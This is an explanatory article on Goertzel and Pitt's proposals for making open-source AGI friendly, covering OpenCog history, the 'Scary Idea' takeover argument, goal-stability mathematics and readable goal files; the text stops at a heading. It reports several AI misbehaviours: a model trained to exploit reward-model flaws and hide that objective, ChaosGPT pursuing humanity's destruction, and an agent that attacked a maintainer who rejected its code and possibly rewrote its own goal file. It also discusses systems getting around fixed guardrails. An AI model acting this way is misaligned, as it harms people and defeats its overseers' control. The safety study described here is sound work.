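# Proposed measures for making open-source AGI more likely to be friendly

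## What the builders proposed, and what they were answering

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to learn and act across roughly the full range of tasks people can do. In the 2000s and early 2010s, some developers tried to build one and published their code for anyone to use. Some of them thought that nobody could guarantee a benign AGI, but that its developers could make one more likely. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt stated this view most fully in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). They took their examples from OpenCog, the open-source AGI project that Goertzel and colleagues had started in 2008.

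The term "friendliness" in the title comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced "Friendly AI" in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) to mean advanced AI that acts for human benefit. Goertzel and Pitt concede that nobody has specified precisely what this means. Goertzel interprets it as "Joy, Growth and Freedom", meaning that a friendly system would promote people's joy and growth, individually and collectively, and respect their freedom to choose.

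Open-source code is published code that anyone may read, run, change and pass on, such as the Linux operating system. Anyone may also fork an open-source project, which means copying it and developing the copy separately. The project's founders can therefore build in safeguards, but they cannot oblige people who fork it to keep them.

### OpenCog and the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute (SIAI), which sought designs with provable friendliness and later renamed itself MIRI. Goertzel had spent years trying to build AGI, first at Webmind, a New York company, and then at Novamente. The two men started out on good terms. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky visited Webmind in 2000 to persuade its staff to stop, or at least to think hard about safety. Yudkowsky also showed him a programming language he was designing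 for AGI. The front matter of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* includes a line of praise from Goertzel. Around 2002, in a response to Yudkowsky's theory, Goertzel proposed instilling values through a combination of explicit programming and teaching by experience. Both methods reappear among the nine measures.

Goertzel became the institute's director of research in early 2007, according to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's *Open Source AI* (2008). OpenCog grew out of that connection. Its first code came from Novamente, which provided the initial funding together with the institute. The developers' project page, *The Open Cognition Project*, listed the institute as a founding sponsor and major financial contributor. In January 2008 the institute funded a full-time engineer, Gustavo Gama, and a part-time AI developer, Joel Pitt, to work on OpenCog. Pitt later co-wrote the 2012 paper.

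By Goertzel's account, the relationship shrank when Tyler Emerson handed leadership of the institute to Michael Vassar. After the institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, Goertzel gave up his title and stayed on as an adviser. In 2012 he and Pitt wrote that the institute had recently come to prefer closed development, in which a selected group works in private. Most of this history comes from Goertzel, though he tells it without much rancour and praises the institute's conferences.

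OpenCog continued without the institute. In January 2012, Goertzel said the design was perhaps half implemented, so he and Pitt were writing about how to raise a mind that nobody had yet built. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes a later redesign called Hyperon. Its developers still aim at AGI "at the human level and beyond", and still expect to get there by combining autonomous learning with human education and supervision.

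### The "Scary Idea"

In 2010 Goertzel posted about his current AGI work on his blog, and commenters told him that building AGI without a proof of friendliness was equivalent to killing everyone. He replied that October with an essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The Scary Idea, as he put it, is that progress toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He had looked for a published argument to that effect and found none, so he assembled one from conversations and online writings. It has four premises:

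1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with only roughly human values may soon diverge into something with little respect for them.
3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level. In a hard takeoff a system improves the machinery of its own intelligence, uses the gain to improve it again, and rises from about human level to far beyond it too fast for people to respond.
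4. A hard takeoff from any design that is not provably friendly will very probably yield a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

If all four premises hold, someone who builds an advanced AGI without a proof will probably set off a hard takeoff, and the resulting mind, like the great majority of possible minds, will probably not value people. Goertzel agreed that this conclusion follows from the premises, but he did not accept them, and he treated each quite differently.

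Goertzel found the claim about random minds "reasonably plausible" but left open the possibility that broad intelligence brings some empathy with it. His main reply was that the claim is irrelevant because nobody proposes to build a random mind. He said people propose to build a mind with friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like architecture, raise it with care and bring it into society. He gave this answer when Anna Salamon presented the random-mind argument to a class he was teaching at Rutgers University. He recounts the exchange in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), a written debate with Salamon's colleague Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director.

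Goertzel disagreed that human values are fragile. He thought them fairly robust because they have changed over time and already take many forms. But those values survived centuries of change inside human beings, so his argument does not quite answer the worry about an approximate copy of them in something else. Goertzel describes human value as "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting" and doubts that anyone can write it down exactly. He and the institute disagree about how large an error in the copy people could live with.

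He thought a hard takeoff was possible but could not estimate the odds. He considered one very unlikely before some system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human. He expected progress to that point to be somewhat gradual, which would leave time to study the systems along the way. He had no strong sense of how likely a takeoff from an apparently friendly but unproven AGI was to end badly. He suspected this would depend on features of the system that researchers would identify by experimenting with early versions.

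Most of this is agnosticism rather than refutation. It seriously weakens the claim that disaster is "highly likely", because several uncertain steps would have to go wrong together, but it does much less to show that the risk is small. Suppose, for illustration, that a hard takeoff has a one-in-two chance of happening, and a one-in-two chance of ending in disaster if it does. The chance of disaster by that route is then one in four, which is far from certain but still an appalling risk. Goertzel accepted that AGI could in the worst case wipe out humanity. He complained that institute members, when challenged, fell back from near-certainty to the platitude that the risk is not zero, but he did not say where between those two positions he stood.

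His complaint about the missing argument was fair, and Muehlhauser accepted it. In March 2012, Muehlhauser wrote that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He promised to write up the arguments for whatever he concluded after working through them.

Neither Goertzel nor Yudkowsky has changed his position much since. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. According to The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book argues that the major AI companies are trying to build AI smarter than humans at everything, and that success would end life on Earth. Goertzel wrote that his reply that year has "largely the same upshot" as the 2010 essay, but he sharpened the point about random minds. The AGIs that people actually build, he wrote,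 will come from a "very biased distribution", because their makers start them off with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. Whether the nine measures can work depends on how far a maker's intentions really shift that distribution.

### Why they gave up on proof

Goertzel and Pitt thought, for three reasons, that a proof of friendliness was not within reach. If it were, it would be sensible to wait for it. First, a proof would probably take dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. Second, it would require a formal definition of friendliness, and moral philosophers have long struggled to formalise human morality. Third, if the proof depended on the system's surroundings, somebody would have to formalise those too, without a complete and consistent theory of physics.

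Goertzel had added two more objections to proofs of safety in the 2010 essay. Proofs in the theory of computation apply to mathematical computers, but an actual machine obeys physical laws, and people keep revising their understanding of those laws, so a new revision could make the proof irrelevant. He also suspected that any system reaching high general intelligence on realistic hardware must be somewhat unpredictable. GOLEM, the closest he had come to a provably safe design, needed far too much computing power to be practical.

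Hibbard took up a dispute between Yudkowsky and another AI researcher, Shane Legg. Legg had offered a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to prove only that the AI's intentions stay friendly as it changes. Hibbard sided with Legg, arguing that intentions have to exist in some physical machine, so a guarantee about intentions is also a guarantee about what happens in the physical world.

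These objections count more against certainty than against proof. Engineers can prove things about a program by assuming that the hardware works, and Goertzel allowed that "provably" might mean something conditional like this. Such a proof could still rule out particular failures. But the goal would still have to be defined correctly, since a proof that a system will always pursue goal G is little comfort if G only resembles what people wanted. Goertzel and Pitt did not claim to have shown that proof is impossible, and said they would love to be wrong.

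### What "biasing the odds" means

A biasing measure is a step meant to make a system more likely to be friendly, without guaranteeing it. The idea assumes that developers can change that likelihood. Goertzel and Pitt take a position between those of Hugo de Garis and Mark Waser. De Garis thought there was almost no chance that a vastly superhuman mind would care about benefiting humans. Waser thought friendliness was almost inevitable because greater intelligence goes with greater cooperation. If either were right, developers could do little to affect the outcome.

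The paper contains two versions of the aim, and they differ in strength. The weaker is comparative. Write F for "the AGI turns out friendly" and M for "its developers took the measure". The measure biases the odds if

P(F | M) > P(F | not M).

The stronger version sets a minimum probability. Goertzel and Pitt want systems "significantly more likely than not to be Friendly", which means P(F | M) must be well above one half. A measure can meet the first standard and still fall far short of this one. Raising the chance of a friendly outcome from 10 to 20 per cent (invented figures again) would more than double the odds of success, but an unfriendly outcome would still be four times as likely as a friendly one.

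Goertzel and Pitt admit that the degree to which their measures would bias the odds "seems impossible to estimate quantitatively", and that any extrapolation from human history to a world of superhuman agents could be profoundly flawed. Without an estimate of the effect or of the starting probability, nobody can say that the measures together raise the probability of friendly AGI above one half. Their conclusion that the combined strategies "should bias the odds" is safe only if it means that friendly AGI is more likely with the measures than without them, and even that depends on how plausible each mechanism is.

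Biasing aims to raise the chance that an AGI is friendly if someone builds one, and a guarantee would raise that chance to one. A ban aims to lower the chance that anyone builds an AGI at all, but Goertzel and Pitt thought governments very unlikely to impose one. They based their argument on a hypothetical "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that makes the public and politicians think useful human-level AGI is close. Before that moment, they argued, a ban would need a line between AGI research and ordinary AI, and a workshop of a dozen specialists had recently failed to agree on tests that might supply one. Afterwards, the benefits would be so obvious that not every country would abstain. A secret AGI programme would also be much harder to detect than a nuclear test, which leaves physical traces that other states can pick up from a distance. Goertzel and Pitt also feared that a ban which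 some states ignored would be worse than none, because it would leave the work to those least concerned with ethics.

Confinement, or "AI boxing", has a third target, which is the harm an unfriendly system could do. Its advocates would keep an AGI in a tightly controlled environment with little access to the outside. Goertzel and Pitt remark in a note that their own advice is almost the opposite. They want the system in constant contact with people while it learns and modifies itself, because they think it would go astray in isolation. A developer could conceivably combine the two approaches by starting with a box and gradually opening it, but they conflict because any channel people use to teach the system also lets it act on them.

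### The nine measures

Goertzel and Pitt number their measures but don't group them. The table keeps their order and adds a rough category for what each measure acts on: the system's design, its upbringing, the pace of development, or agreement about values and conduct.

| No. | The measure in plain words | Acts on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build a system able to acquire every kind of ethical knowledge that people use, from remembered cases to explicit rules | Design |
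| 2 | Teach it ethics through rich contact with people, suited to its stage of development | Upbringing |
| 3 | Give it stable, explicit goals arranged in a hierarchy | Design |
| 4 | Keep the early rounds of self-improvement fairly slow, with people closely involved | Pace |
| 5 | Link it tightly with the "Global Brain" of people, computers and the internet | Social agreement |
| 6 | Help people with opposed views reach a real consensus on values | Social agreement |
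| 7 | Create a community of AGIs that support one another | Social agreement |
| 8 | Advance AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics in step | Pace |
| 9 | Develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later | Pace |

The fifth and seventh measures fit this sorting least well. The fifth, linking AGI with the internet's collective intelligence, would let a wide variety of people train a young system at once and let its builders gather a consensus on values for its goals. The seventh is a society of AGIs with similar ethics, in which the others could correct a member that began to go wrong. Goertzel and Pitt grant that this gives no protection against a member that undergoes a hard takeoff while its ethics shift.

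Few of the nine measures depend on open source. A closed laboratory could also write explicit goals, teach its system patiently and slow down its self-improvement. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledge this by calling their focus on open projects "non-exclusive". In *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI* (2015), the philosopher John Gray Cox took up their phrase about biasing open-source AGI and asked which ethical theories could be used in building and educating an AGI. Cox thinks mainstream theories suit this purpose badly.

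No item on the list covers how closely the human developers should work together or what rules they should hold one another to. Proposals on these points come from Goertzel and Pitt's case for open development, which precedes the list, and from Hibbard. The three were allies in this. On a web page about open and transparent AI, Goertzel recommends Hibbard's paper, the 2012 article, and a petition attached to a short piece that he, Hibbard and others had written.

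Goertzel and Pitt call their preference for openness an intuition and do not try to prove it. They distrust self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". Public code attracts more criticism than private code, and they cite the programmers' maxim that with enough eyes on a program all its bugs are shallow. They argue that secrecy protects less than it appears to, because outsiders can seize a closed group's work by force, rivals can subvert its leaders, and a member can defect. They acknowledge that a malevolent group could fork an open project but see no rigorous way to weigh that danger against the others.

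Hibbard argues that whoever designs a superhuman AI acts for all of humanity, whether or not they see it that way, and that people who act for others can be corrupted. The usual remedy is to let those others see what their agents are doing, which for AI means an open design. He also argues that without a proof that a design will stay friendly, the next best thing is for as many intelligent people as possible to search it for flaws. If somebody does produce a proof, outsiders will still need to check it for mistakes and confirm that the program meets the proof's conditions.

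Hibbard also thought that working in the open improves how developers behave. In 1989 he released Vis5D, a program for displaying data in three dimensions, as open source. The generosity of its community surprised him, while the community around a proprietary system in his own university department was full of mistrust. He calls this evidence anecdotal. It also comes from a field where nobody had much to gain by betraying the group, whereas he expected the temptation to corruption in AI to be intense.

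## Explicit goals that other people can read

The third measure on Goertzel and Pitt's list is to give the system explicit goals. An explicit goal system is a part of the program that stores goals as data, which the rest of the program uses when choosing what to do. Developers can read these goals, and so can anyone else if the code is public.

Pei Wang, who designed the NARS reasoning system, distinguishes two meanings of "goal" in *A General Theory of Intelligence*. In the looser sense, a goal is a regularity in a system that describes the state it settles into or the direction it develops in. In NARS, a goal is a statement that the system attempts to realise. An observer could say in the loose sense that a river's goal is to reach the sea, but the river contains no statement of that goal.

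Goertzel and Pitt think "goal" is mostly a descriptive term when applied to humans. People adopt goals and drop them, pursue several that conflict, and often act with no apparent goal. They can also be wrong about which goal they are pursuing. Some evolutionary psychologists argue that everyone is ultimately trying to spread their genes, but Goertzel and Pitt doubt that this explains much of what people do.

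Goertzel and Pitt tentatively recommend explicit goals, which depart from human psychology. They acknowledge that the human brain is known to support at least moderately ethical behaviour, while nobody has comparable experience with engineered goals. But they argue that people often behave badly, especially when they hold power without oversight, and that nobody can predict what human-like motives would do in a much more intelligent mind or a different body. They trace human empathy partly to touch in infancy and to breathing in time with other people. A robot or a video-game character has neither, so a copy of human motivation inside one would already be something new. This is a decent argument that copying human motivation is risky, but a much weaker one that engineered goals are safer.

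### The 2012 design

The developers first write one or more top goals. The system then uses its own intelligence to derive its other goals from them, though teachers or programmers may guide it. An agent with the top goal of keeping people company might derive the subgoal of learning their language, and from that the subgoal of listening to conversations.

Explicit pursuit of these goals should then govern a "significant percentage" of what the system does, which Goertzel and Pitt deliberately leave below 100 per cent. OpenCog mixes goal-directed activity with what they call spontaneous activity, because a system that hasn't yet found a route to its goal may need to try things without one. They expected this to alarm people who wanted provable friendliness. They answered that the system could check its spontaneous behaviour for predicted harm to the rest of its goals, though this protection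 depends on how accurately the system predicts harm.

Goertzel and Pitt also want the goals to be fairly stable. They would place each goal in a network of related concepts, rather than represent it crudely as a number that must stay above a threshold, such as a store of energy. The network gives the goal its meaning and makes it harder to remove. If the surrounding concepts describe the goal well enough, they may keep influencing the system in much the same way after someone deletes the goal itself. Goertzel and Pitt add that this may depend heavily on the architecture, and they leave open whether the top goals should be unchangeable.

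One of an AGI's top goals should be to better understand its other top goals and how they relate. A system that recognises a conflict between two goals can look for a balance, while a simpler system might keep switching between them.

However, the network that protects a goal from deletion also makes it harder to read. Anyone can understand "Help people flourish", but what a system does about it depends on everything it has connected to "people" and "flourish". Those connections will change as the system learns, and the top goal of understanding its goals better encourages such changes. Someone could check the line every week and find the same words without noticing that their meaning had changed completely.

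The goals that OpenCog used in 2012 were much more modest. Its agents lived in a virtual world, and their top goals were to satisfy demands from the Psi theory of the psychologist Dietrich Dörner. Energy kept the agent functioning, certainty encouraged it to explore and to predict its surroundings better, and affiliation led it to seek the company and attention of other agents. Goertzel and Pitt were trying to learn how several demands interact, and they admit that they did not choose these ones specifically to promote friendliness. They say that demands such as energy would need tempering with socially responsible ones. So the experiments they describe did not test friendly top goals, which the project still had to choose by some process of agreement.

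### Predicting a choice from the goal file

An example with invented numbers shows what a reader can and cannot learn from explicit goals. Suppose an agent in a virtual world has a goal file that gives energy a weight of 0.6 and company a weight of 0.4. The agent can walk to food or walk to a player and talk. For each action, it estimates the change in its energy and company, multiplies each change by its weight, and adds the results.

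| Action | Change in energy | Change in company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | +0.5 | 0 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
| Talk | −0.1 | +0.6 | 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18 |

Someone who reads the file and knows the estimates can predict that the agent will eat. If they think it should be more sociable, they can also see what to change. Swapping the weights gives eating a score of 0.20 and talking a score of 0.32, so the agent talks. This is the best case for readable goals, because the reader can both predict the behaviour and correct it.

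Now suppose the agent has learned that players usually hand out food. It expects talking to raise its energy by 0.3 instead of lowering it by 0.1. Talking now scores 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.42, and the agent heads for the player. The goal file hasn't changed, and the agent is following it exactly. The prediction fails because the reader knew the agent's goals but not its current beliefs.

Habits can also make the prediction wrong, because they bypass the calculation. Goertzel and Pitt say that OpenCog expresses its explicit goals in uncertain logic but also has implicit goals, which it stores as "maps" of habitual activity. They concede that other processes may sometimes make a system act against its explicit goals. Suppose the original estimates still hold, but past rewards have given the agent a habit of approaching any player it sees. If that habit determines three decisions in ten,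 a reader who always predicts "eat" will be right seven times in ten. The errors will all come when a player is in sight, and a friendly system's behaviour matters most around people.

The file is still useful in that case, because a developer can record what the agent does, compare it with what the file implies, and look for the habit. Without explicit goals, the developer would have no definite prediction to compare with the behaviour.

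### Keeping goals through self-modification

Readable goals are less useful if the system later rewrites its own code and inadvertently ends up with a different top goal. Goertzel called this "goal drift" in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (2008).

His first substantial answer was a design that keeps a few parts fixed. He described an early version in *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010), a blog post named after a friend's remark that such a system needs a traditional Chinese parent to nag it about its original goals. The parent is a Goal Evaluator outside the system, which scores every possible future world by how well it fulfils the goal. Inside the system, an operating program controls behaviour, a Searcher looks for better programs, and a Predictor estimates what each candidate would lead to. A fixed Tester checks candidate Predictors against the system's records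 of the past. A fixed Metaprogram then installs the program with the highest expected score:

score(P) = Σ Pr(W | P) × g(W), summed over possible worlds W

Here Pr(W | P) is the Predictor's estimate of the probability that program P leads to world W, and g(W) is the Goal Evaluator's score for that world. The system can become far more intelligent by replacing its operating program, Searcher and Predictor with better ones, but its goal includes preserving this overall arrangement. The Goal Evaluator therefore gives low scores to worlds that result from programs that would bypass it, and the Metaprogram does not choose those programs.

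Goertzel conjectured that such a system could be proven to keep its architecture as it pursued its goal, provided that the Goal Evaluator works correctly and nobody tampers with the hardware. He got partway through a proof and put it aside. In *GOLEM* (2014), he developed the approach into a "meta-architecture" that developers could wrap around many different AGI systems, and argued informally that it might preserve its initial goals while radically improving its intelligence.

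The proposal depends mainly on the assumption about the Goal Evaluator. To score possible worlds, the Evaluator must recognise good ones, including those unlike any its designers imagined. Goertzel acknowledged this in the 2010 post. He judged that keeping a formally defined goal fixed was probably easier than updating it as the world changes while preserving its "spirit", which he called very subjective. Giving the Goal Evaluator its own evaluator, a "Chinese Grandparent", only moves the problem to that second evaluator. An Evaluator that could do all this would also be far too complicated for anyone to read like a list of goals.

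Goertzel later turned against fixed parts. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he argues that unchangeable components, guardrails and AI guardians will not work for systems at or above human level. He says the adaptable parts will often find ways around the fixed ones, and a capable system could also ask, bribe or bargain with people to change the parts it cannot change itself. This last objection applies directly to GOLEM, which needs people to leave the hardware alone.

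His alternative is a metagoal, which is a goal about how the system's other goals may change. Let G(t) be the goals at time t, and let d measure how different two sets of goals are. The goal-stability metagoal directs the system to modify itself so that

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t−N)), where c < 1

Each change in the goals must be at most c times as large as the one before. If the first revision moves the goals by 10 units and c is 0.5, the next moves them by at most 5, the one after by at most 2.5, and so on. The total movement cannot exceed 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20 units. With c at 0.9, the limit is 100 units, so the metagoal protects the original goals well only if the first change is small and later ones shrink quickly.

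Goertzel also appeals to the Contraction Mapping Theorem, which concerns a rule F that moves points around in a space. If F is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two points by at most some fixed c < 1, then F leaves exactly one point unmoved, and applying F repeatedly brings every other point closer and closer to it. He treats F as the process that turns the system's probable states in one period into its probable states in the next. He argues that the metagoal makes F a contraction on average, so that the system settles into a stable pattern.

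This step looks doubtful because the theorem requires F to bring systems with different goals closer together, while the metagoal only shrinks successive changes within one system. Two systems that each kept their goals perfectly would stay as far apart as they began. If F were a contraction over all possible goals, a system that started out kind and one that started out cruel would end up with the same goals, regardless of what the developers wrote at the beginning. The simpler sum over shrinking changes gives a better argument for stability and does not need the theorem.

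That sum assumes that the changes keep shrinking. Goertzel expects random influences to prevent this, and predicts that the goals will settle into a small, steady "tremor". He compares the system to a damped oscillator, but a spring pulls an oscillator back toward a particular position, while the metagoal only discourages change and doesn't pull the system back toward its original goals. Ten thousand independent steps of one unit in random directions typically leave a system about 100 units from where it started, or 10,000 units if something consistently pushes the steps the same way.

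The paper's other aim is moderated goal evolution, which lets goals change but limits the pace. One version sets a target for how far the goals could plausibly vary during a period, and the system brings its own estimate of that variation steadily closer to the target. Another version limits each change directly:

d(G(t+N), G(t)) ≤ k

Letting the goals move by at most k in each interval slows the change but doesn't cap the total. After n intervals the goals may have moved by as much as n × k, so if k is one unit, they could be 100 units away after 100 intervals. People watching the system would at least have some time to notice the change.

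Goertzel bases this version on Schauder's theorem. Under the theorem, a continuous rule that maps a compact, convex set into itself leaves at least one point unmoved. Compact roughly means that the set has no gaps at its edges and does not extend without limit, and convex means that a blend of any two members is also a member. The system's metagoal is therefore to stay within a set of designs like this, avoid changes whose effects jump abruptly, and search intelligently among possible modifications, perhaps by simulating them. The unmoved "point" is a statistical pattern of behaviour, within which the goals can keep changing. Goertzel thinks this approach suits minds with enough computing power to simulate many variants of themselves, which the first AGIs will probably lack.

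In the more ambitious versions, the system may also revise the metagoal and the measure d. A system that can redefine distance could make a huge change count as a tiny one, so Goertzel requires each new measure to stay close to the old one, as measured by the old one. He lists several ways the approach could fail. The system might put too little effort into the metagoal, a rare shock might overwhelm it, or d might fail to capture the ways the goals are drifting. He describes his proofs as rough sketches and says he wants to bias how systems develop, without an absolute guarantee.

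Goertzel's team now has a system on which to try some of this. *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* describes OmegaClaw, the first product of the Hyperon project that an ordinary person can chat with. One OmegaClaw agent, Max, took a mathematical paper about honesty, related it to its own past behaviour, and modified itself accordingly. This is a striking example of an agent changing itself for an ethical reason, but a single episode can't show whether an agent's goals drift, because drift would show up only over many rounds of change.

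### Would a capable system keep a foolish goal?

The mathematics of goal stability assumes that a system could keep almost any goal as it grew more intelligent. Goertzel disputed this in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), where he and Luke Muehlhauser discussed philosopher Nick Bostrom's Orthogonality Thesis. According to the thesis, a system's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on which final goal it can have.

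Goertzel accepted that this might be true in principle but thought people could learn little about practice from it. He proposed an "Interdependency Thesis" instead, according to which a system's level of intelligence strongly affects which goals it is likely to have in the actual world. Bostrom had thought that a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that cares about human welfare. Goertzel replied that calculating pi does not require a superintelligence. He expected a superintelligence given that goal and connected to the real world to end up with "some different, less idiotic goal".

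Muehlhauser could not see why an AGI would throw out its final goals, since it judges its options by them. It also has a reason to protect them, because a system that drops the goal of calculating pi will probably calculate less of it. Bostrom counted goal preservation among the "convergent" goals, which many intelligent agents would probably pursue because they help with a wide range of final goals. Muehlhauser added that if designers hard-wired rules against pursuing convergent goals, a superhuman AGI would look for a way around the rules. Goertzel made much the same point about fixed components twelve years later.

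Goertzel answered that even if these convergent goals are useful for a "wide range" of other goals, the AGIs people actually build may not adopt them. He suspected Bostrom of assuming that AGIs would arise through a process like natural selection, when engineers might design them carefully. He also doubted that "optimising" would be a useful description of most of what a superhuman mind does. A commenter on the dialogue pointed out that some people already spend their lives happily working on pi.

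Muehlhauser's argument about pi is stronger, because Goertzel never explains what would make the system judge its own goal idiotic. Goertzel's emphasis on practice is more persuasive, given his earlier point that nobody proposes to build a random mind. But then the link between intelligence and sensible goals comes from the developers, so it would not hold for a developer who wanted something else.

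The dispute also affects how much people can learn from reading a goal file. If Muehlhauser is right that a capable system will keep its top goals, the file is good evidence of the system's future goals, but a small mistake in it could be disastrous. If Goertzel is right that a capable system may discard a bad goal, the file is weaker evidence, and the system might discard a good goal too. Goertzel's position requires intelligence to undermine foolish goals but not kind ones. He admitted that his intuitions went beyond his arguments, and said the same of Muehlhauser's. He could fully defend only the claim that OpenCog "might turn out benevolent if raised properly".

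### Looking for goals that nobody wrote down

Today's leading language models have no goal file of the kind that Goertzel and Pitt wanted. Their behaviour comes from their weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Inspectors can't read a goal directly from those numbers, so they have to infer it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested how well people can uncover a language model's hidden objective. They trained a model to please the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. They first taught it about supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. It went on to exploit others that it had never been rewarded for exploiting. The researchers also trained it not to reveal its objective when asked.

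Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that are easier to interpret.

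This is encouraging for open development, because outsiders who have the weights and the training data can do what the three teams did. The evidence is thin, because only one team lacked full access and the teams may have differed in skill. The teams had also been told to investigate the model, and they were looking for something that researchers had planted in it. Many developers publish only the weights, without the training data that the successful teams could search.

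Some companies now publish documents that describe the behaviour they want from their AI models. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026), OpenAI calls its Model Spec a "public description of how we want our models to behave". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the new version's underlying values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The new spec also includes a chain of command for deciding which instructions apply when they conflict.

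OpenAI's Model Spec resembles a set of top goals, and anyone can read it. In the OpenCog design, the program consults its goals when it chooses an action, whereas OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec, and the training may not fully succeed. OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version and that it is exploring new training methods, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). If OpenAI changed only the published document, its existing models would behave as before.

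Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so neither the model nor the reader learns from them what to do in hard cases. A reader of such a document can learn what the company intends and still be unable to predict what a model will do when two values conflict.

The Spec covers more than the model's behaviour. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that it also includes public commitments about how the company trains and deploys its models. One is to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. Outsiders would struggle to check that from the model's answers alone, but the document is still useful because it gives critics a standard to hold the company to.

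### Easy to read, easy to rewrite

The main difficulty with readable goals is that anyone who can read them in the code can usually change them too. An anonymous user demonstrated this in April 2023 with Auto-GPT, an open-source program that let OpenAI's GPT-4 plan and carry out tasks in a loop. Auto-GPT's users typed in their goals as ordinary text. This user entered goals that included destroying humanity and establishing global dominance, and named the result ChaosGPT. It searched the web for powerful weapons, tried to recruit another AI agent, and posted on Twitter, but accomplished nothing.

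ChaosGPT's goals were explicit, so nobody needed an audit to discover them. It failed mostly because AI agents in 2023 were so limited, so its failure offers little reassurance about more capable ones.

In a 2026 case, an agent with a much milder file did more harm. OpenClaw is open-source software for running AI agents, and each agent has a text file, SOUL.md, that describes its character. In February, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun offered a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

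The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md, and Shambaugh published it in a post that the AI Incident Database reproduces as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and tells it to have strong opinions, push back, not "stand down", and champion free speech, but also not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how unremarkable the file was. It contained no order to harm anyone and none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. A careful reader might have predicted that the agent would be rude, but probably not that it would write a 1,100-word personal attack on a volunteer.

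It isn't clear who wrote the lines that seem to have mattered. OpenClaw's standard file invites the agent to revise it, and the operator claimed not to know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared. Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the attack without its operator's direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. In the most likely case, he thought, the operator had supplied several of the file's lines and the agent had edited and added to them. These estimates are one person's judgement, based partly on an anonymous operator's account that he couldn't verify.

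If the agent did write some of those lines, its goals drifted and the changes were recorded in plain English. The file included an instruction to tell the user about any changes. Open-source programmers use version control, software that records who changed each line of a program and when. A protected record of this kind for the goal file would have shown who wrote each line, which was Shambaugh's question. It could have prevented the attack only if somebody was reading the changes, and this operator seldom sent the agent more than ten words at a time.

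Version control also works only for people who want to use it. Somebody who forks an open project can rewrite the top goals in an afternoon and run the copy privately. Outsiders who read the original project's goals would then learn nothing about the copy. Encrypting the controls might make them harder to change, but it would also prevent the inspection that makes explicit goals attractive.

Goertzel and Pitt's network of related concepts offers a little more protection. If someone carelessly deletes a top goal, the concepts around it may keep the system behaving roughly as before. Someone who deletes it on purpose can also remove those concepts, or retrain the system until they no longer matter. That would take more work than editing a line of text, and still more if the system had learned its values through long experience with people, because those values wouldn't be stored in a single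 line.

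## Raising a system to have human-like values

A top goal such as "help people flourish" is of little use to a system that doesn't know what flourishing looks like. Goertzel and Pitt thought the system would have to learn most of this from people. Their first measure is to build a system that can take in every kind of ethical knowledge people use, and their second is to teach it through long and varied contact with humans. They saw reasonably strong arguments that human values are too complex for any compact set of logical rules, and cited Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who had argued for combining formal rules with learning from experience.

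In Muehlhauser and Goertzel's 2012 dialogue, Goertzel said that a finished OpenCog would start out as "a sort of idiot savant childlike mind" and would learn to deal with the world roughly as children learn from parents and teachers. Bugaj and Goertzel's *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction* suggests that an ethical intelligence should act on a logically coherent system of principles and that its own experience should contain examples of those principles at work, which implies that giving it a list of rules would not be enough.

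### Six kinds of memory, six ways of teaching

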